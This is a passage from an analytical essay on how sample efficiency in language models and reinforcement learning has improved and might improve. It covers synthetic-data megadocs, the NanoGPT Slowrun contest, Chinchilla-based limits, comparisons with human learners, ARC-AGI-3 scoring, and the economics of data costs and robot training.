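The researchers got more from the same approach by joining related text into one very long document, a "megadoc". Placing all the rewritten versions of a document in a row, with the original at the end, raised the multiplier to 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80 instead. Megadocs apparently help because a model can train on them for about five times as many steps before it overfits. With the training settings that suited simple rewriting, megadocs still helped, but generating more text no longer increased their advantage.

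These methods also help when combined with ensembling, though the gains don't fully multiply. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, each kind of synthetic text lowered the asymptote of 3.31 by at least 0.12. By the formula above, a reduction of 0.12 has about the same effect as training on 1.5 times as much data. But text generated by a model of the same size, trained on the same data, brought almost no benefit to a large ensemble. Such text seems to give a single model some of the benefit of ensembling, which an ensemble already has.

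The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the synthetic text had been trained on text outside the 200 million tokens. The multipliers therefore measure how far a given stock of web text goes when a capable model is already available. They don't show that anyone could build the whole system from 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that the gains come only from knowledge in that model's earlier training, because the synthetic text helped a model five times as large even more. That is some evidence for their view, but they did not train the model that wrote the text from scratch on the same limited data.

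Developers who want a model for a particular subject usually train it on general text first and finish with the scarce text on that subject. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed some general text back into the final stage. Their models had 150 million parameters and trained on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were on the target subject. The added general text improved prediction of the target text, with sample-efficiency multipliers of up to 1.87 in ordinary fine-tuning and up to 2.06 in "mid-training", where both stages share one learning-rate schedule. For code, the benefit disappeared when the models had already seen most of the target text during the first stage.

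The same paper shows how strongly a multiplier depends on its baseline. Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to the mid-training schedule alone improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.77 to 9.92, depending on the subject. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model. For mathematics, lowering it only in the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, had the same effect as using 28 times as much data. A researcher who kept the weaker schedule as the baseline and changed the schedule and the method together could have reported a very large multiplier, even if the new method only doubled data efficiency.

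### A contest with a fixed amount of text

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest that rewards learning from less text. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens, and the lowest loss wins. The name is a reply to "speedruns", contests to train a model in the least time, which discourage slow methods even if they need little data. The main track has almost no limit on computation. Q Labs also runs tracks capped at 15 minutes, one hour and two hours on a single machine with eight graphics cards, and notes that entrants use very different approaches depending on the cap.

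In March 2026, a few weeks after the start, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. If this gain were comparable with the earlier multiplier of 5.17, the multiplier would have roughly doubled between September 2025 and March 2026.

The two numbers don't form a trend, because they come from different text and different reference recipes. Kim and colleagues had tuned their reference for scarce data, including repeated passes over it. The contest's reference losses, listed in *q0* (2026), a paper on training for very many epochs, start at a poor 4.73 for 100 million tokens. Q Labs' starting entry costs about $12 to train and has a loss of 3.402. If it was scored on the same text, it already matched the reference trained on 3.9 times as much data before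 anyone competed. The methods aren't independent either. In the Hacker News discussion *NanoGPT Slowrun*, the organizers said that they had adopted strong regularization (measures against overfitting, such as high weight decay) and ensembling from the 2025 paper.

The reference curve also flattens as the number of tokens grows, so small reductions in loss can raise the multiplier a lot. The curve's loss falls by 0.85 between 100 and 200 million tokens, but by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion. An entrant can therefore raise its multiplier from 10 to 14 by lowering its loss by just 0.08.

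*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 million tokens and lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes. On the contest's reference curve, a 0.15 drop is equivalent to using about 1.3 times as much data when starting from the loss at 200 million tokens, and about 1.7 times as much when starting from the loss at 600 million tokens. Comparing losses is therefore safer than comparing data multipliers when two studies start from different points.

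Their method is also relevant to the worry that tuned settings won't transfer to larger models. Earlier recipes kept settings such as weight decay fixed as models grew, and the models' loss could rise when developers used more computation. Baron and colleagues instead used small runs to fit formulas for how the best settings change with size. The formulas still worked with up to 12 times as much computation, at least on one kind of text.

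Other researchers are adding methods to prevent overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the text on every pass, for example by replacing random tokens or having the model predict from right to left. Each alteration they tested delayed overfitting and lowered the loss, much as altered images had helped DrQ learn to walk.

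### How much data a larger model can save

Without any new recipe, developers can save data by making the model larger. There is a limit to this, which follows from the best-known scaling law, published in 2022 by DeepMind researchers and named after their model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the loss from limited model size, and the third is the loss from limited data. Because the terms are added, a larger model can remove the second but cannot reduce the third.

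The saving depends on how large the second term is to begin with. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger therefore means using about 1% less data. The first change lowers the loss by about 1% of α × A/N^α, and the second raises it by about 1% of β × B/D^β. At the best division of the budget these cancel, so

A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β

Now let the model become infinitely large, so that the size term disappears, and reduce the data to D′ until the loss is back where it was:

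B/D′^β = B/D^β + A/N^α = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 8.5, or about three doublings of sample efficiency. Most of that reduction comes early, with ten times as many parameters giving a factor of 3.7 and a hundred times as many giving a factor of 6. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the limit as about ten and argues that other constants would not change the nature of the result.

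That goes too far, because the limit depends heavily on the exponents. If both were 0.1, it would be 2^10, or 1,024. The limit also depends on the starting ratio of data to parameters. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text because such models are cheap to run, and Kim and colleagues mention ratios of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual compute-optimal 20. For a model trained at that ratio, the size term is much larger than the data term, and by the same formula an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 200 times less data. Most of that saving would come from reversing the choice to use extra data, not from better learning.

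The constants also depend on the training recipe, which in this case uses fresh text only once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that such laws don't distinguish a billion new tokens from 100 million tokens read ten times. When Kim and colleagues trained increasingly large models on repeated text with the usual weight decay, the loss eventually rose, which the Chinchilla formula cannot describe. With higher weight decay, the loss again fell as models grew, but the exponent for model size was 1.02 instead of 0.34.

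A new recipe can therefore move the limit. Halving B, for example, would reduce the data needed at the limit by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, even though the ratio of 8.5 between an optimal and an infinite model would stay the same. The calculation limits how much data developers can save by scaling one recipe, but not how few tokens some other recipe could learn from.

### One-off gains, better exponents and repeated doublings

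A recipe that lowers B but leaves β alone saves the same factor at every amount of data. A recipe that raises β saves more as the amount of data grows. Suppose an old recipe has β = 0.28. One successor needs a fifth of the data throughout. Another has β = 0.35 but is no better than the old recipe at a billion tokens. If E is the same for all three, the successors would need the following amounts to match it:

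| Old recipe | Fivefold constant gain | Exponent of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.2 billion | 1 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 0.25 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |

An experiment at a billion tokens would lead researchers to choose the wrong recipe for a model trained on 10 trillion. The similar exponents in the 2025 paper suggest that high weight decay and ensembling give a constant gain, like that of the first successor.

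Neither improvement is a trend over time. For sample efficiency to keep doubling, researchers have to find new gains of similar size at regular intervals, and most of the gains described here can be made only once. Once the weight decay is at its best value, raising it by another factor of 30 would only make the model worse. In an ensemble of K models, the loss above the asymptote shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. Going from one model to two therefore gives about half the improvement of an infinite ensemble, and each later model adds less.

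A multiplier of 5.17 is about 2.4 doublings (log2(5.17)), but a single study has no time interval, so the doubling time depends on the starting date we choose. It is a little over two years if we start from the 2020 paper that made a weight decay of 0.1 standard, and about one year if we start from the 2023 work on repeated data that underlies the standard recipe. One could even argue for a starting date in the last century, because ensembling is decades old. All of these dates are consistent with the experiment, and none lets us predict when the next factor of five will arrive.

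A contest with fixed text and a fixed reference curve could eventually show how fast sample efficiency improves, because every record has a date. Its first months are the worst to extrapolate from, since entrants begin by adopting methods that others have already developed. A steady rate would appear only after entrants had used up those methods. Even then, a forecaster would have to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger computing budgets, for instance by following the tracks with a time limit.

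## Human learners as a yardstick

Nobody can calculate the minimum text a learner needs to master English, or the minimum practice it needs to learn to drive, so people are the usual yardstick for how much room for improvement is left. If a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours, then the minimum for a learner that starts with what a teenager knows is at most 20 hours. For a machine with that knowledge, it may well be lower, because people get tired, forget most of what they see and cannot copy a skill from someone else's brain. A machine without that knowledge might need far more practice.

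### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls "close to a million fold" more.

At 2,000 words an hour, a person would need 100,000 hours to take in 200 million words, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. That is nearly every waking hour from birth, so the 200 million figure is probably too high and therefore understates the gap between people and models. The size of the model's training set affects the gap more. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much text as the person, rising to 500,000 times at 100 trillion tokens and a million times at 200 trillion. Developers of leading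 open models have reported training sets of about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times the human figure.

These ratios compare amounts of data, not sample efficiency, because people and models don't reach the same level of performance. A frontier model can answer questions about law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, which no single person can, and it predicts the next word of a text better than people do, but it fails at things that most adults find easy. Nobody knows how much of its training text the model would have needed just to match one adult.

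A closer comparison gives a model only as much text as a person gets. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for an adult, and even their best training recipe left a model about as uncertain when predicting the next token as if it were choosing between 24 equally likely ones. Models like these fall far short of an adult's command of language even with the same amount of text, but this comparison doesn't show how much more text would close the gap.

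### Driving lessons and robot arms

Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even if the 16 years before that count as training, he thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so Patel's claim implies between 93 million and 930 million hours of driving data. Tesla's customers have driven roughly 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, which fits the claim if Tesla could learn from all of it. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles autonomously, or about 7 million hours. That is only 70 times a teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. The same 7 million hours are more than 300,000 times the 20 hours of practice, so the ratio depends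 mostly on whether childhood counts as training.

Hardware may explain some of the rest. The network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, which in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, and small networks generally need more data than large ones to perform equally well. But nobody has yet produced a competent driver by training a general learning program on 16 years of video, games and books, followed by 20 hours behind the wheel. Those who think current algorithms lack something important see this as evidence. Others suspect that it just takes more computation than anyone has been willing to use.

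Patel's third example is robotics. A person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks on their own. The arm's hardware is therefore good enough for any task the operator can make it do. But the operator already understands the goal and knows how to reach, grasp and judge distances, so only the controls have to be learned in those few hours.

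### What evolution could have supplied

Evolution may have done for people what pre-training does for models. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network, since frontier models take up terabytes and only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. Each of the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the whole genome is about 0.75 gigabytes, even less than the 3 gigabytes Patel cites. Evolution can't have specified the brain's connections one by one. Patel thinks it more likely found good settings and objectives for learning during life.

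However, useful knowledge can take up very little space. In the earlier combination lock example, knowing which two of the four moves to use made the search about a million times shorter, yet fewer than 3 bits can specify one of the six possible pairs. An inherited tendency to see the world as made of solid, lasting objects could similarly save a child a lot of data while taking up little of the genome. Humans could therefore still inherit a large advantage, even though the genome is too small to store connection strengths.

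Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned in childhood. Players of a simple platform game assume that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. When the researchers disguised the objects so that these assumptions no longer helped, people's finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Most of the disguises barely affected an RL agent in a smaller version of the game, because it had never used such assumptions.

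The brain's size probably explains less. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, which is a very loose equivalence, the brain is 20 times as large. By the Chinchilla formula, a model 20 times larger than a compute-optimal one would reach the same loss with about 4.5 times less data. Even if both exponents in the formula were 0.1, the saving would be only about tenfold.

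Models that have already read trillions of tokens still learn new skills slowly, and neither evolution nor childhood explains why. As Patel points out, an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI developers, however, employ hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each skill. In GRPO, a common RL method for language models, the model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise it once or twice.

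### Counting what people see and feel

Children also learn from seeing, touching and moving, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sensory input is included. This narrows the gap considerably, to a factor of 100 if a person receives 100 billion tokens and a model 10 trillion, or 10,000 if the figures are 10 billion and 100 trillion.

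Patel doubts that sensory data matter much for general intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no source, and the claim is doubtful for children who grow up signing, since sign language is language too. Blindness is better evidence for his view, because vision supplies most of the sensory data. Still, a blind child may learn by hearing, touching and moving around what other children learn by looking. The example shows that people can do without any one stream of sensory data, which is weaker than showing that they can do without all of them.

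Researchers also have no agreed way to convert what people see into tokens. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig eyes, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. If the second eye adds 20% more information, a child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at 4 bits per token. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the training set contains.

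At the same 4 bits per token, what the eye sends comes to 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's estimate. Much of it is repetitive, so this figure overstates how much a child can learn from it. The gap between humans and models is large for text, but for total experience it could be large, small or even reversed, depending on how experience is converted to tokens.

### Learning within the context

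Language models can also learn without further training. Their parameters stay the same, and they work out what to do from the text in their context, the material they can take into account at one time. For example, a model given the documentation of an unfamiliar programming library can often use the library correctly after a single reading. It learns the new task from a few thousand tokens, about as many as a human programmer would read.

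In-context learning is the best reply to the claim that models always need enormous amounts of data for each new skill. Pre-training lets models learn some new tasks from little data, as growing up does for people. But a model loses what it learns in context when the context ends, unless the system saves it somewhere, and developers probably wouldn't hire so many experts if models could learn every skill by reading instructions. The size of the gap between models and people depends on the kind of learning, and Patel's ratio of training tokens does not measure how well a model learns in context.

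### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games that measures this kind of learning and compares it directly with human learning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and simple physics.

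A sample here is one action in the game. The foundation does not count reasoning between actions. It had ten members of the public try each game, and it takes the upper-median action count of those who finished a level as the human baseline for that level. With five finishers, this is the third-best result. If the baseline is h actions and an agent needs a, the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, awards

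min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that needs as many actions as the human baseline gets full credit for a level. One that needs twice as many gets (1/2)², or a quarter, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels contributes 1/15 of a game's score and the last contributes 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent has finished.

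Because of the square, an agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people take scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The score depends on both how fast an agent learns and how far it gets.

No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37%, under an earlier rule that compared agents with the second-best of ten players. Under the revised rule, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. The record had risen to 7.8% by July, when Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

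This rise does not give a doubling time for action efficiency, because most of it must have come from finishing levels that earlier models failed. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a finished level usually earns about 4% or more. Opus 4.6's total of 0.50% therefore means that it failed almost everything beyond the opening levels. Taking the square roots of the two scores would wrongly treat the whole rise as a gain in action efficiency, with a doubling time of a month and a half.

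The score also depends on what the model can remember. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A second harness also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, and with it Astra scored 99.9%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Sol could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, as the second harness allows models to do.

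According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This probably refers to the second harness, since an agent that did this on 96% of all levels should score far above 62.7%. If so, the human baseline was not an upper limit in these games, nor was it one for the agents that reached human-level scores on Atari 100k.

More reasoning can replace some actions. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because it took fewer actions and so required fewer calls to the model. This differs from the usual tradeoff in RL, where using fewer samples tends to require more computation.

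### What an action count leaves out

The score on ARC-AGI-3 excludes both a model's pre-training and a human player's childhood. The comparison is fair in that sense, but a high score doesn't show that a model has learned from as little total experience as a person.

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, measured how much difference earlier training can make. They trained a small network of 35 million parameters to predict the next screen in 20 of the public games, and checked its predictions for 69 rules, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. The network learned during play, with 20 updates after every action. Starting from random parameters, it correctly predicted on average 35.0% of the cells that a rule changed. After pre-training on recordings of other games, the average was 69.1%, with the same actions and the same number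 of updates. Without updates during the game, the pre-trained network's score was 18.4%. The network needed both earlier knowledge and new learning to reach the highest score, but a count of actions in the new game would be the same in all three cases.

Developers can also prepare a model for this type of game. Anthropic was still developing Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize attributes the model's result to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would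 expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic did.

### From a gap to a date

It is tempting to turn the gap between people and language models into a date. If people are G times as sample-efficient and the doubling time is T months, closing the gap takes log2(G) doublings, or T × log2(G) months. The table uses 11 and 5 months, Dorner's averages for state-based and pixel-based control:

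| What counts as data | Gap | Doublings | Years at 11 months each | Years at 5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and senses, low estimate | 100 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Text and senses, high estimate | 10,000 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Text only, 10 trillion training tokens | 50,000 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 6.5 |
| Text only, 100 trillion training tokens | 500,000 | 18.9 | 17.4 | 7.9 |

For text alone, the gap is about 16 to 19 doublings, which would take about 14 to 17 years at the slower rate and 6.5 to 8 years at the faster one. A tenfold error in the gap adds or removes only 3.3 doublings, or about three years at 11 months each. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it multiplies the whole result. With Dorner's full range of doubling times, 4 to 24 months, closing the gap could take 5 to 38 years.

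Even that range is not a forecast for language models, because Dorner measured progress in games and simulated movement, and much of that progress came from reusing stored experience. Language-model developers can also repeat text, but Kim and colleagues' standard recipe already did so, and their best trained ensemble was only 3.75 times as data-efficient as that recipe, a gain of fewer than two of the 16 to 19 doublings. The 5-month rate is even harder to apply to language models, because image-based agents were catching up with state-based ones, which have no equivalent among language models.

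Language models may not have had a comparable trend. Patel thinks it is unclear whether their training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and attributes most of their improvement to more and better data. To find the right doubling time, researchers would have to choose a fixed level of ability, such as an adult's reading comprehension, and track over several years the fewest tokens anyone needed to train a model to that level.

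## Whether commercial use rewards learning from less data

Dorner expected sample efficiency to become more valuable once companies used deep RL widely for economically relevant work, and thought this would speed up progress. Economists call this mechanism induced innovation. When one input becomes expensive compared with the others, inventors have more reason to find ways to use less of it. John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. He expected more labour-saving inventions, for example, if wages rose faster than the price of machines.

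W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm gains from any cut in its total costs, whichever input it saves. A firm can still save more on an expensive input. If robot time makes up 90% of the cost of training an agent and computation 10%, halving the robot time cuts the total by 45%, while halving the computation cuts it by 5%. But if researchers know several ways to halve the computation and none to halve the robot time, they will probably work on the computation.

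David Popp tested the theory in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil crises. He found that inventors turned to energy technologies when energy prices rose. In the long run, a 10% higher price went with about 3.5% more energy patenting, and more than half of the response came within five years. Popp also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors, and found that this mattered too.

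An effect of that size would change a doubling time only moderately. If research on data efficiency responded to prices as energy patenting did, doubling the price of data would multiply the research by 2^0.35, or about 1.27. If progress were proportional to research, a doubling time of 11 months would shorten to 8.7 months. To shorten it to 6 months, the price would have to rise almost sixfold. Data may well behave differently from energy, and a patent count doesn't measure how much energy the inventions saved. Still, a forecaster who expects a commercial speed-up should allow for a delay of several years.

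Machine-learning researchers can reduce their use of an input much faster when nobody has tried to save it before. Dorner mentions DAWNBench, a contest that compared how quickly and cheaply entrants could train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. Between October 2017 and September 2018, the lowest cost fell 184-fold, or perhaps 88-fold if one starts from a different early entry. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months over six years, which would be only a 1.6-fold reduction in 11 months. The comparison is loose because training costs also depend on hardware and rental prices. But it suggests that a new incentive can temporarily speed up savings well beyond the long-run rate, as retuning Rainbow did for sample efficiency.

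### The price of a step

A step on a physical robot can cost thousands of times as much as one in a simulator. Dorner cites a price of $25 for a billion frames in DeepMind Lab, a collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds. Suppose a robot costs $20 an hour and takes 10 steps a second, or 36,000 an hour. Then

price of a robot step = $20 / 36,000 ≈ $0.00056

price of a simulated frame = $25 / 1,000,000,000 = $0.000000025

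A step on the robot costs about 22,000 times as much as a simulated step, or about 5,600 times as much if the simulated agent acts only on every fourth frame, as most Atari agents do. A billion steps on the robot would cost about $556,000 and take a single machine more than three years.

Whether a developer should spend more on computation to save steps depends on both prices. Let K be the cost of the computation, D the number of steps and p the price of a step. Spending ten times as much on computation to halve the number of steps changes the total cost from K + pD to 10K + pD/2. This saves money only if

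pD > 18K

The steps must therefore cost more than 18 times as much as the computation. In the milder exchange described in the first section, quadrupling the replay ratio halves the data needed and doubles the total computation. That pays if pD > 2K. For a run of one million steps, or about 28 hours on the robot, the limits are:

| Where the agent practises | Cost of a million steps | Tenfold exchange pays if computation costs less than | Twofold exchange pays if computation costs less than |
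|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | $0.025 | $0.0014 | $0.0125 |
| Robot at $20 an hour | $556 | $31 | $278 |
| Robot and supervisor at $60 an hour | $1,667 | $93 | $833 |

Suppose the developer rents a graphics card for the same 28 hours at $2 an hour, or $56 in total. For the unsupervised robot, the tenfold exchange would raise the total cost from $611 to $833, even though each step costs thousands of times more than a simulated one. The twofold exchange would lower it to $389. If somebody has to watch the robot, the tenfold exchange also saves money, lowering the total from $1,722 to $1,389. Expensive samples therefore encourage developers to buy sample efficiency with computation, but only while the extra computation costs less than the samples it saves. More exchanges become worthwhile if computation gets cheaper and robots and supervisors don't.

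Each doubling of sample efficiency also saves less money than the one before. If a robot needs 1,000 hours to learn a task at $20 an hour, the first doubling saves $10,000, the second saves $5,000 and the tenth saves about $20. A company with only one task to teach would lose interest long before then, but a company with thousands of different tasks would have a reason to continue.

The commercial reward for learning from less data can jump when training first becomes cheap enough to be worthwhile. Suppose a trained robot would earn $1,000 over its working life but cost $20,000 to train. Four doublings of sample efficiency would cut the training cost to $1,250, which is still too much. A fifth would cut it to $625 and make the robot profitable. Commercial interest could then rise suddenly, and fade as training became a small part of the total cost. Cheaper robots make training profitable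 sooner, but they also weaken the incentive to save training steps, because each step costs less.

### When customers supply the data

Dorner acknowledges that successful products can generate so much data that companies no longer need models that learn from less, especially if many applications are similar enough that data from one can help train another. Some of this data costs almost nothing extra to collect, because it records work that people have to do anyway.

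A fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots, each working 16 hours a day at 10 steps a second, would produce 576 million steps a day, more than eleven times as many as DQN took to learn an Atari game. When a new kind of box arrives, the operator might care more about finding the few useful recordings than about learning from fewer of them. Tesla is in a similar position with its driving data, since its customers pay for the cars and do the driving.

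Software can reach this stage even faster. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it used RL to improve Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab learned from whether users accepted its suggestions, and it received more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor could release a new version and gather the data for the next update within about two hours, during which Tab would receive some 33 million requests. The improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

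Cursor used an on-policy method, a type that accounts for almost none of the sample-efficiency records Dorner collected. But Cursor had so many users that it had little reason to choose a method that reuses old data. Tab meets Dorner's condition of RL in commercial use, but its success didn't depend on learning from few samples.

Deployment helps less when the data from one customer are of little use to another. A robot that has packed millions of boxes has learned little about repairing a pump. New companies also start without a fleet, so a sample-efficient method could help them compete with companies that have years of recordings. In some fields, data accumulate slowly no matter how many customers a company has or how much it spends. Twenty years of stock-market history, for example, contain only about 5,000 trading days.

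### Training costs spread over billions of uses

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a company can afford to use a lot of expensive data if enough people use the resulting model. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, because a human career is short and a person can work on only one project at a time. An AI model can work on many projects at once, so its developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

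Suppose a developer spends $50 million on data to teach a model one skill. The data cost 5 cents per session if customers use the skill in a billion sessions, but $5,000 per session if they use it in only 10,000, in which case the developer will probably not teach it. The argument is therefore strongest for common tasks. Patel thinks that much office work consists of such tasks, but that many jobs, including software engineering, also involve problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. Automating those jobs would be uneconomic if each new problem required collecting thousands of examples.

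Spreading the costs over many users makes inefficiency affordable, but the developer still gains by reducing it. Halving the data in this example saves $25 million whether the model serves a thousand people or a billion. The number of users matters mainly because it changes the value of other work the developer's researchers could do. With a billion sessions, an improvement that customers would value at 10 cents per session is worth $100 million, four times the saving on data. It would make sense for the developer to improve the product first, unless doing so requires better sample efficiency.

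A model that learns from less data might also cost more to run. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of the data-efficiency start-up Flapping Airplanes, suspects such models may be larger than current ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview. In the example above, halving the data saves 2.5 cents per session, so the developer loses money if the new model costs 3 cents more per session to run. Distilling the model into a smaller one can reduce the running cost, but it won't necessarily make every data-efficient method cheap to use.

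### Buying examples and places to practise

Language-model developers can also pay people to produce the data they lack. Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts to create training data. The advertised roles include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings and consultants who prepare market-research templates. Patel says the industry earns "billions a year" but gives no source.

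Reports from 2025 make that figure plausible. Reuters reported in July that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, while its rival Scale AI had $870 million. In September, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as copies of business software, where a model attempts tasks and a program checks the result. Anthropic's spending was only planned, and Surge's revenue includes more than one kind of data work, so the figures don't add up to an estimate of the market. They do show that single companies were paying or planning to pay sums comparable with the cost of large research programmes.

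Expert examples and environments work best together. In an environment, the model generates many attempts and trains on the successful ones, so Patel describes RL as turning computation into good data. But this works poorly while the model almost always fails, so developers first train it on expert examples to raise its chance of success. Once it succeeds often enough, additional attempts require only more computation, so reducing their number mainly saves computation.

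High spending on data could mean that companies will keep making up for poor sample efficiency by buying more data. But in Hicks's theory, such an expense also encourages people to look for savings. A company that spends $1 billion a year on data would save about $500 million a year with a method that needed half as much, if prices stayed the same. Buying data takes weeks or months, while finding a better learning algorithm may take years or fail, so spending would likely rise first even if a speed-up were coming.

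Patel suggests that competitors catch up by training on the outputs of leading models, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can't copy training methods this way. If he is right, purchased data give a company only a brief advantage. A secret method for learning from less data could last longer, which adds to the incentive to develop one. However, Patel uses the short lag to argue that data have driven most recent progress. If so, leading companies have gained more from buying data than from learning to use less of it.

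### Learning times on physical robots

Physical robots are the clearest test of Dorner's condition, because their samples are expensive and the companies that use them don't have billions of users. In December 2018, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues reported that Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, had learned to walk from scratch in about two hours. In August 2022, Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine reported in *A Walk in the Park* that the Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, could learn to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes.

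That is a sixfold reduction in 44 months, or a doubling time of 17 months assuming the two tasks are equivalent. This rate is slower than most of Dorner's averages but within the full range. However, the robots had different bodies and controllers, and the experiments shared no standard for how well the robot should walk. Smith and colleagues also combined existing algorithms, including frequent updates on stored steps, with a carefully tuned controller, rather than relying on a new learning principle.

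Another experiment from 2022 shows how much the definition of the task matters. In *DayDreamer*, Philipp Wu and colleagues used a learned world model to train an A1 to roll off its back, stand up and walk, without anybody resetting it after each attempt. This took about an hour, three times as long as in *A Walk in the Park*, but the robot had more to learn and less help. After about ten more minutes, it had adapted to people pushing it.

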